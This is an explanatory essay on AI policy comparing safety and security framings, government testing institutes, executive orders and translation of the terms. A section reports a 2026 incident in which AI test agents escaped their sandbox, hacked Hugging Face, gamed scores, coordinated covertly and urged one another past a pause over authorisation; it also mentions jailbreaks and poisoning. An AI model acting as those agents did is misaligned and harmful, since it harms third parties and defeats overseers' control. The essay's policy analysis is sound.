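# Safety and Security Framings of AI Policy: Which Government Bodies Lead and Which Countries Cooperate

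## Government AI testing bodies and how they began

Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other that autumn. Both were called the "AI Safety Institute", and both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The US work now also involves the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks.

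Officials mainly describe the dangers of advanced AI as a matter of either safety, meaning harm to people whatever its cause, or national security, meaning threats from adversaries, criminals and rival states. The choice may affect which agency leads, what testers look for, who sees the results and which foreign governments take part. These effects are harder to establish than the testing bodies' name changes suggest.

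A *framing* is a way of describing a problem that picks out what is under threat, what threatens it and who should respond. Suppose people in a town fall ill from the tap water. If the mayor treats this as a public-health problem, the health department takes charge. Its staff sample the pipes, look for a broken filter or farm runoff, and publish the results so that residents know whether to boil their water. If the mayor treats it as sabotage, the police or the security service take charge. They look for a culprit and may withhold the results to avoid alerting him. New evidence can also move the case from one agency to the other. An inspector who finds a cut padlock at the reservoir has good reason to call the police, whatever the mayor said. In AI policy, new facts and new descriptions have often arrived together, so a new description may not be the only reason a different agency takes charge.

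### What testers do with a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody can infer its dangers from its intended use. A model that qualifies as frontier this year may no longer qualify next year. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, acknowledges that the term is contested and defines it as "the cutting edge" of the technology.

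American officials wanted a definition that lawyers could apply. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 30 October 2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. The last of these can happen without a malicious user, so the definition covered more than deliberate misuse. Until the Commerce Department set replacement criteria, the order's reporting duties applied to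 any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

*Pre-deployment evaluation* means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. The developer gives government testers access to the unreleased model, frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this practice at NIST's own testing body, the US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Removing the safeguards is useful because a finished product will usually refuse to help with a nerve agent, and the refusal shows only that the safeguard held on that attempt, not what the model knows or what a user who got round the safeguard would obtain.

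The UK government planned tests in four areas:

- misuse, such as help with cybercrime, biological and chemical science or acquiring weapons;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- the strength of the safeguards and the security of the system itself;
- loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself without a human's help.

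Companies already run many such tests on their own products. Britain argued that a government tester was needed because companies had no common standard of quality, outsiders could not verify the results, and some tests require secret information. For example, an examiner checking whether a model gives correct help with a nuclear weapon has to know the correct answer, which few people outside government may lawfully know. CAISI's agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the US government contribute through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on models that were still unreleased.

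The UK government said at the outset that its institute would not certify any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It also warned that tests might not find the limits of what a model can do. Tests can provide good evidence that a model is dangerous but weaker evidence that it is safe, because a better prompt or a longer attempt might have revealed a dangerous ability that the tests missed.

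### Access by agreement

Governments can test AI models mostly because developers let them. Britain founded its institute in 2023 without regulatory powers, and the institute relied on priority access that leading companies had pledged to its predecessor earlier that year. The American institute works under agreements with individual companies. Its early agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, provided for access to major new models before and after their release. In May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

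Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on the powerful models they were training. President Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for the national defence. Companies had to disclose who held the model weights (the trained parameters, in effect the model itself), how they protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. They did not have to give officials a model to test. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

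His own Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, deals mainly with AI and hacking and also relies on voluntary cooperation. It invites developers to give the government a 30-day window to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The White House finalised the framework for these tests at the start of August and kept it voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

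According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, a company that agrees to testing gains closer collaboration with defence and civilian agencies but faces more probing questions about its model's architecture, training data and test results. The service also identifies a gap in that major developers can decline. The early agreements with NIST left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public reporting. By May 2026, NIST had renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary.

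Although the testing is voluntary, the US government can still impose restrictions on developers. The same briefing mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and companies deciding whether to cooperate with testing almost certainly know this.

### Bletchley and the first two institutes

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that ministers announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a permanent institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter by the technology secretary (Donelan, 2023). The following week he hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He argued for public testing on the grounds that only the companies building new models were checking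 them, and that they should not "mark their own homework", as Rappler reported.

The summit produced two agreements with different memberships. One was the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement that AI poses significant risks. The AI Safety Institute later counted 28 countries behind it, including the United States and China. The other was an agreement on testing new models before and after release against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as taking part on the second day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China was not on the list. Sunak called the governments in this smaller group "like-minded", and their statement referred to working with governments that had "aligned interests".

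The smaller group of countries for joint testing dates from the first summit, when officials still used the term "safety". This timing is evidence against blaming a later security framing for China's absence from the group. The British institute's remit also included national security from the start. The UK government defined AI safety as the prevention of harms "deliberate or accidental", and it planned to draw on defence and national security experts. The institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and stayed within the science and technology ministry.

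In Washington, Biden signed his order two days before the summit opened. It required the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, to write guidelines for red-team testing and help provide places to do it. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards for American industry. On 1 November the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced a new institute inside NIST to support this work, and in particular to evaluate the most advanced models. The institute would cooperate with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations", starting with the British one.

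NIST's testing guidelines under the order would not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, meaning the networks that handle intelligence and military work. Biden addressed those uses a year later in a separate White House memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which went to the director of the NSA and other intelligence chiefs. The civilian institute and the intelligence agencies therefore had separate instructions before Trump returned to office.

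The institute continued after the order that prompted it ended. It became CAISI and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change came after Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* calls a linguistic change. The center remains small, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026). The British body, now the AI Security Institute, has over 100 technical staff. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), it served as a model for institutes in Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore,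 which joined it in an international network.

### Four kinds of public body

Standards bodies, regulators, intelligence agencies and defence ministries can do different things, so it matters which of them takes charge of AI. The table gives the usual pattern, with American examples.

| Kind of body | Example | Power over an AI developer | Openness | Usual foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
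| Standards body | NIST | No power to compel. Its guidelines bind only when a law, regulator or contract adopts them | High: it normally publishes its methods and guidance | Counterpart institutes and international standards organisations |
| Regulator | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (for cars) | Can set and enforce binding rules, within limits that a statute fixes | High for rules and decisions; companies' trade secrets stay confidential | Regulators of the same industry abroad |
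| Intelligence agency | NSA | No general power to regulate companies. It can set secret test criteria and classify results | Low: secrecy is the default, with some public guidance | Close intelligence allies, above all the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) |
| Defence ministry | Department of Defense | Mainly a customer's power: it sets terms for what it buys and controls its own systems | Mixed: it publishes policies and budgets but keeps much testing secret | Military allies, such as NATO members |

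The difference between a standards body and a regulator is the easiest to overlook, because both produce documents with technical requirements. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page revised in September 2026, describes the agency's work as research, testing, guidelines and spreading good practice, and does not mention rule-making. In the Associated Press's comparison, the car-safety regulator crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and then sets national standards that manufacturers must meet.

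Executive Order 14110 shows how a guideline can pass from a body that issues voluntary guidance to one that can enforce it. The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks into safety guidelines for the owners of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. Officials with authority over those industries were then to take steps towards making all or part of the guidelines mandatory. A company that ignored the mandatory guidelines could be breaking the law, even if the text had hardly changed.

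Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA leads a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. This process determines whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and so falls within the voluntary review. Developers may therefore be tested against criteria that the public cannot inspect.

The Defense Department has another interest in the models because it wants to use them. In June 2026 Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. A ministry that tests a model as a buyer checks whether it will do the job, and its tests can leave out harms to the public.

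The entries on openness and foreign partners describe habits that these bodies formed long before frontier AI, and they are less reliable than the entries on legal power. CAISI is part of a standards agency but has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. The White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, however, the NSA joined NIST and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing ten practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions without instruction, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices are voluntary, and none of the three agencies regulates AI developers.

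Britain's AI Security Institute is a research directorate inside a science ministry, and it does not fit neatly into any of the four rows. Like a standards body, it can test and advise but cannot forbid companies from doing anything. It chooses its partners more like a security agency does. It lists risks to national security among the things it evaluates, and it speaks of sharing its findings with "allies".

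## What safety and security mean in AI policy

Officials use the words "safety" and "security" for at least four different ideas, so two people who agree on the word may disagree about what work should be done.

- Safety can mean freedom from unintended harm. On this meaning a system is safe if its own faults do not hurt people. Engineers who build aircraft and power stations usually use the word this way.
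- Safety can also mean protecting the public in general. The UK government used this broad meaning in its 2023 founding paper for the institute, and extended it to psychological, social and economic harm.
- The security of AI systems means protecting models, their weights and their data from attack or theft. The UK government defined this separately in the same document.
- National security concerns threats to the state and its citizens, usually from an adversary. Scholars use the word *securitisation* for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat of this kind.

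Confusing these meanings can leave no one responsible for a whole class of risks. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming that the rules will address attackers, while the policymakers who write them use the narrower meaning and leave attackers out. Something similar happened with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had a framework for managing device risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to ensure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. A law passed in 2022 made this compulsory. Research funding in the United States also follows the division. The National Science Foundation excluded work on defending against adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems, while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded such work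 under a separate programme.

### Two ways to draw the line

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by what needs protection. Safety work tries to prevent harm that an AI system might inflict on the world outside it, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Security work protects the system itself from malicious outsiders, such as someone who "poisons" a model by adding false examples to its training data. A secondary distinction is whether there is an attacker. Security researchers nearly always assume one and safety researchers often do not, though attackers can also cause the harms that safety researchers worry about.

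People should measure risk differently when there is an attacker. Accidents happen at fairly stable rates, so engineers can estimate those rates from past data. Attackers, however, look for the weakest point and keep returning to it. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs by accident once in a million uses might occur every time if an attacker controls what leads to it.

The difference can also be expressed mathematically. Let L(θ, x) be the loss, or amount of harm, when a model with parameters θ receives the input x. A safety engineer typically chooses θ to minimise the average loss over inputs from ordinary use, while a security engineer minimises the maximum loss over all inputs an attacker could supply. A filter that stops 99% of bad outputs therefore lowers the average but may leave the maximum unchanged, because an attacker needs only one input that gets through. The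 two aims can also conflict, since training a model to resist deliberately misleading inputs tends to make it less accurate on ordinary ones.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, sort risks by intention. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions". They define AI security as its resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". In their example, the remedy for a message changed in transit depends on whether someone meant to change it. If a noisy line causes random errors, the receiver can detect them with a checksum, a short number calculated from the message and sent with it. A checksum is useless against an eavesdropper who alters the message and recalculates the number, so the sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

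The two papers classify most examples the same way. Both treat tampering with training data as a security problem and an AI system that pursues its own aims against its operators' wishes as a safety problem. They differ mainly on malicious use. Qi and colleagues treat a criminal's use of a model to hurt people as a safety harm because the harm falls on the outside world, though security is also needed to stop him from defeating the model's safeguards. Lin and colleagues classify deliberate misuse as a security matter. They accept that a broad meaning of "safety" can help in public debate, but they think it has become too vague for research and regulation. Their example is the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which counted preventing AI from being "used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety.

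The definitions of safety and security proposed by Lin and colleagues do not cover a criminal who asks a model for help in plain words and gets it. Their definition of safety excludes the case because he intends harm, and their definition of security excludes it because he does not attack the model's data, algorithms or operations. Yet they list "intentional misusers" among the security threats and the avoidance of inherently harmful instructions among a chatbot's safety goals.

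Intention can also be hard to determine. Qi and colleagues mention users who feed a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. The inputs were adversarial in effect, but an intelligence agency would regard few of those users as adversaries.

### Is there an adversary?

The usual quick way to tell safety from security is to ask whether there is an adversary. The table applies the definitions to five cases. Its last column is a judgement about which bodies would have the strongest claim to lead.

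| Case | Qi and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | UK government, 2023 | National security? | Likely claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical model misreads a scan | Safety | Safety | Safety | No | Medical-device regulator |
| A person seeks a model's help with a pathogen | Safety harm; security of the safeguards | Security, most clearly if he tricks the model | Safety | Yes | AI testing institute, with defence scientists |
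| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security | Security | Depends on the thief | Police; intelligence agencies if a foreign state is involved |
| A benefits system is biased | Safety | Safety | Safety | No | Benefits ministry, equality regulator, courts |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Safety for OpenAI; security for Hugging Face | Safety, unless the agents' own aims count as intentions | Safety | Disputed | FBI, state attorneys general |

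Every definition gives the same answer in the medical case. Lin and colleagues use the example of a model that misclassifies an X-ray because of a flaw in the image. If the model instead misread the X-ray because an attacker had poisoned its training data, both papers would reclassify the case as security, and police might look for the attacker. But the FDA would still have to decide whether the device was fit for patients, since its duties now include cybersecurity. An agency that focused only on attackers could make things worse, because a model hardened against attacks may misread ordinary scans more often.

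The pathogen case has an obvious adversary, yet the British government has treated it as a matter of both safety and security. In 2023 the work went to the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples began with chemical and biological weapons. ADS, the trade body for British aerospace and defence firms, reported in *UK AI Security Institute established* that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. But the institute's plans had already included defence experts before the name changed.

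The two headings do change what counts as a failure. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute about "jailbreaks", inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Critics say that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous, which is a reasonable objection if the concern is harm to the public. A security researcher would reply that the safeguard still failed. In the pathogen case, a safety tester would check whether the answer brings the user closer to a weapon, while a security tester would check whether the model can be made to answer at all, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

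Of the five cases, stolen weights are the easiest to label but among the hardest to assign to a government body. Under all the definitions, the theft is a security matter even if nobody is harmed, but it is not necessarily a matter of *national* security. If an employee takes the weights to a competitor, the police and the courts can handle it as they would any theft of trade secrets. If he sells them to a foreign intelligence service, counter-intelligence officers will want the case. The thief may also remove the safeguards and help somebody build a weapon, which would make the theft a danger to the public. The UK government warned in 2023 that poorly protected weights were one way determined people could misuse AI.

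A security framing can leave out bias. For example, a model that scores benefit claims might wrongly flag members of one ethnic group for fraud checks. Lin and colleagues treat inherent bias as a safety problem, and the British institute originally planned to test for it. Kyle's examples of security risks were weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, none of which resembles a biased benefits system. Another body then has to deal with the bias, most likely the ministry that bought the system or an equality or privacy regulator.

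The adversary criterion also fits poorly if officials learn about the bias and keep using the model, because the harm is then not quite unintended, but nobody has attacked anything. If fraudsters discover which claims the model tends to ignore, the same fault becomes a security problem too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The adversary criterion is hardest to apply to a real incident in which AI agents broke into a company without any human telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, as testers often do, and meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models exploited flaws in an internal software server, reached the internet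 and searched for solutions. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

At first, people reasonably took the breach for an outside attack. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The company spoke of an "agentic attacker" and suspected either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one that anybody could download, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice its agents' hacking until after the FBI had been told, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

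When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it filed the notice under "Security" and called the event a "security incident". Five weeks later its technical report treated the event as a failure of alignment as much as of security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* put it. (Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend.)

The label for the Hugging Face breach changed because investigators found out who, or what, had caused it, even though the damage was the same. This is a serious practical weakness of the adversary criterion, because defenders have to respond before they know the cause. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), Microsoft's David Weston said that defending against such a breach still depends mainly on basic security practices.

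Leading Western commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's own investigators reconstruct the attack because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The investigators used a Chinese model on their own computers instead.

With the full facts available, the definition by Qi and colleagues gives a fairly clear answer for each company. OpenAI's was a safety failure, because its system harmed outsiders, while Hugging Face's failure to keep an intruder out of its own systems would ordinarily be a security failure.

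For Lin and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the attack was intentional, which is harder to settle. OpenAI did not intend it, and a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", while noting that it still had a goal to reach. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. Written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what drives a model, and it would be rash to infer human-like malice from it. A defender does not need to settle the question of intent, because something was searching Hugging Face's systems for weaknesses and adapting to what it found, which is the behaviour that security methods are designed to handle.

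Legal liability is also unsettled. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. They raise the same question about Anthropic, whose models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that a US company with good safeguards might escape liability if a user defeated them, because the user's act could break the causal link between the company and the harm. That defence looks weak here because no user's act came between OpenAI and the harm to Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself.

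In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) sees a straightforward comparison with older cases. He asks why nobody is charging OpenAI and how the incident differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. He also argues that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would be "an international crisis". That is plausible, and if he is right, the developer's nationality would turn a testing accident into a national security matter even though the fault and the damage were identical.

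The same event drew in both the police and officials concerned with unsafe products. The FBI was involved early, and CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more details, citing the safety of its products. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

### Why loss of control fits neither category

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer effectively constrain what it does. The UK government described such events in 2023 as accidents to avoid, and both research papers would put them under safety. The causes of the Hugging Face incident support that choice, because they lay inside OpenAI's models and its testing arrangements. OpenAI identified four patterns:

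- The agents cheated, looking for ways to get a high score without doing the task.
- They persisted with tasks that seemed impossible.
- They communicated when they were supposed to work separately, by leaving notes for one another on the internal server.
- They adopted goals from one another. One agent paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

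The fault was internal to OpenAI's system, as it can be when a bridge collapses, but unlike a bridge, the agents did something close to working around a repair. When OpenAI rebuilt the internal server in early July, which wiped the agents' message board, they found a new way to post messages and get back online. To Hugging Face, the effects looked like a competent hacking campaign, with stolen credentials, previously unknown software flaws and a division of labour.

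For this reason the usual methods of safety engineering can mislead. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up about 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Anyone who had judged the agents by their behaviour on a typical task would have badly underestimated the danger.

OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT's customers. That reduction is less reassuring when one agent's discovery can spread to many others through a shared message board, though it would be excellent for an ordinary accident rate.

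Security methods also miss some risks. A tester who measured only hacking ability would have learned that the model could break into a company, but not that it would do so without being instructed to. Testing for that requires studying how the model behaves when it gets stuck, when it meets other agents and when nobody seems to be watching.

OpenAI responded with both security and safety measures. It isolated its test computers more strictly and began to monitor the models' reasoning more widely, as a security team would. It also began training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike advised on the intrusion, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour.

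An agency's name doesn't reliably show whether it covers loss of control. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* mentions public funding for research on "unintended autonomous behaviour or potential loss of control", even though the institute no longer has "safety" in its name.

### One word for both ideas

The English distinction between safety and security does not carry over neatly into several other languages. Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both, Russian uses *bezopasnost*, and German uses *Sicherheit*. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán (2024)*, a chapter in a book on the language of danger, treats the English, German and Chinese words as "similar-but-different" concepts, so even a standard dictionary translation can shift the meaning a little. Speakers of these languages can still distinguish an accident from an attack by adding other words, but a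 translator into English has to choose between "safety" and "security".

Translators have rendered the Chinese word *anquan* as "security" in one AI policy document and "safety" in a similar one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese white paper on technical standards for AI as *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*. In a note, the translator explains that *anquan* can mean either word and that "security" seemed more appropriate for most of the text. CSET used "safety" for a later Chinese standard on generative AI. That standard lists more than 30 risks, including biased algorithms, leaks of personal data and wrong answers about China's political system. It also requires companies to assess the security of their hardware supply chain. English-language policy would normally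 treat these as separate subjects for separate agencies.

Either choice can mislead an English reader. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) uses "AI security" for the subject of another Chinese white paper, but the text under that heading discusses ethics and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which most English speakers would call safety. Someone who saw only the title might expect a paper about hackers or weapons.

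Translating *anquan* as "safety" can mislead in the opposite direction, because the word also appears in *guojia anquan* (国家安全), which translators render as "national security" or "state security". Hellström explains in *Security* that this term refers to consolidating the Communist Party's rule and protecting it from domestic and foreign threats, and that it extends to culture, the economy and social stability. A Chinese promise to make AI "safe" could therefore include political controls that a Western negotiator had not considered.

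French has two words for safety and security, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but nuclear and aviation specialists use them in opposite ways. In nuclear power, *sûreté* is the prevention of accidents, and *sécurité* is the usual word for protection against theft and sabotage. In civil aviation, *sécurité* is the prevention of accidents, and *sûreté* is protection against hijackers and bombs. A translator working on AI has to decide which precedent to follow. Spanish uses *seguridad* for both ideas, and nuclear specialists write *seguridad física* when they mean protection against deliberate acts.

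These differences have mattered in international cooperation on nuclear weapons. Qi and colleagues explain that the United States often found it easier to share safety technology than security technology, because details of how it protected its weapons could reveal weaknesses in its systems. Officials therefore had to specify whether they meant safety or security, especially when the other side spoke Chinese or Russian.

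Qi and colleagues warn that a country might join talks on "AI safety" and be surprised to find security on the agenda, though they do not cite an AI agreement that translation has damaged. Translation can also obscure simple announcements. If a Chinese translator used *anquan* for both the old and new names of the British institute, readers would wonder what had changed.

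## How official language has moved since 2023

Writers on AI policy often write about the *securitisation* of AI, a term with a stricter meaning in political science than in most commentary. It comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers whose best-known book is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their theory, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody persuades others to treat it as one.

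Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, list what this takes:

- a speaker who presents something as a threat to survival;
- a "referent object", which is whatever the speaker wants to protect, such as a state or humanity;
- an audience that can accept or reject the claim;
- exceptional measures, such as secrecy or action outside the usual procedures, which become legitimate if the audience accepts the claim.

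A speech that makes the claim is only a "securitising move", which fails if the audience doesn't accept it. The theory doesn't address whether the danger is real, since people can ignore a sound warning and believe an invented one. So a researcher who calls a minister's speech a securitising move is not accusing the minister of making the threat up.

Officials can treat the same AI capability as a matter of ordinary politics, a risk or a threat. Suppose a model can give useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. In ordinary politics, officials weigh the cost of testing the model against its value to medical research. If they argue from risk, they identify conditions that could lead to harm and add a margin of safety, such as requiring tests before release. If they argue from threat, they name the enemy who would use the model, and they may keep the tests secret or act without the usual scrutiny.

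Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the argument from risk as a milder form of securitisation because it still sets AI apart from other policy areas. Two of their examples help to distinguish securitisation from ordinary politics. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on their training and test results, which could count as ordinary politics because drug and aircraft makers have similar duties. A system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first.

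Talk of an AI race assumes the danger is that a rival will develop advanced AI first, so it calls for faster development. It can sound like talk of the technology itself as a threat, because it also invokes national security and usually names China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Someone who saw the technology itself as the threat would be unlikely to support such a programme.

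### Three movements in the names

Officials have removed "safety" from most of the prominent names in the field, and reporters tend to treat these changes as a single trend. When the international network of testing institutes changed its name in 2025, MLex ran the headline *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*.

| When | Earlier name | Later name | Emphasis of the new name |
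|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI Safety Summit (Bletchley) | AI Seoul Summit | None |
| February 2025 | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit (Paris) | Opportunity |
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | Security |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Innovation |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Measurement |
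| Early 2026 | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit (India) | Opportunity |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Innovation |

The replacement words have different implications. "Security" suggests that someone hostile is behind the danger. "Innovation", "action" and "impact" shift attention from harm to benefit, and the officials who use them often want lighter rules. "Measurement" avoids both the question of hostile intent and the debate over harm and benefit. A government can adopt one of these framings without the others. It could treat AI as a grave security threat and regulate it heavily, or promote it with little concern for adversaries.

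### Paris and the turn to opportunity

The focus of the summits moved towards opportunity, although their titles are a rough guide to what governments discussed. South Korea left "safety" out of the title of its May 2024 summit but kept it on the agenda. Governments there released a statement of intent to cooperate on "AI Safety Science", and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said it was building on that statement when it launched that November.

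Official language turned towards opportunity at the Paris AI Action Summit. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that President Macron wanted to promote an optimistic view of AI, and that the summit's themes were innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access for all. The French hosts had therefore changed their emphasis before any American spoke. India kept the same emphasis with its AI Impact Summit. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network was preparing for that summit.

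J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, addressed the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he said, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. The transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives his four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
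- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias and could not become a tool of censorship.
- AI should create jobs for American workers.

The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* introduces the speech with a blunter line, that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". But Vance also said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", according to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet.

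Vance also raised security concerns, accusing authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said his administration would block such efforts, "full stop", and promised that the most powerful systems would be built in America with American chips.

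Vance's speech supports two of the three movements, depending on the passage. He wanted to protect the American lead and free speech, and he saw the danger in foreign governments, including European regulators who were "tightening the screws" on US companies. Because he did not present AI itself as a threat, the speech is a poor example of the securitisation of AI in the Copenhagen School's sense, despite its mentions of adversaries.

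Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's remarks as "a much-needed paradigm shift" after the British and Korean summits, which he described as focused on safety.

### Britain chooses "security"

Three days after Vance spoke, Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle gave as a reason that AI systems had shown a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. Britain may also have been partly following the United States, which it had just joined in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

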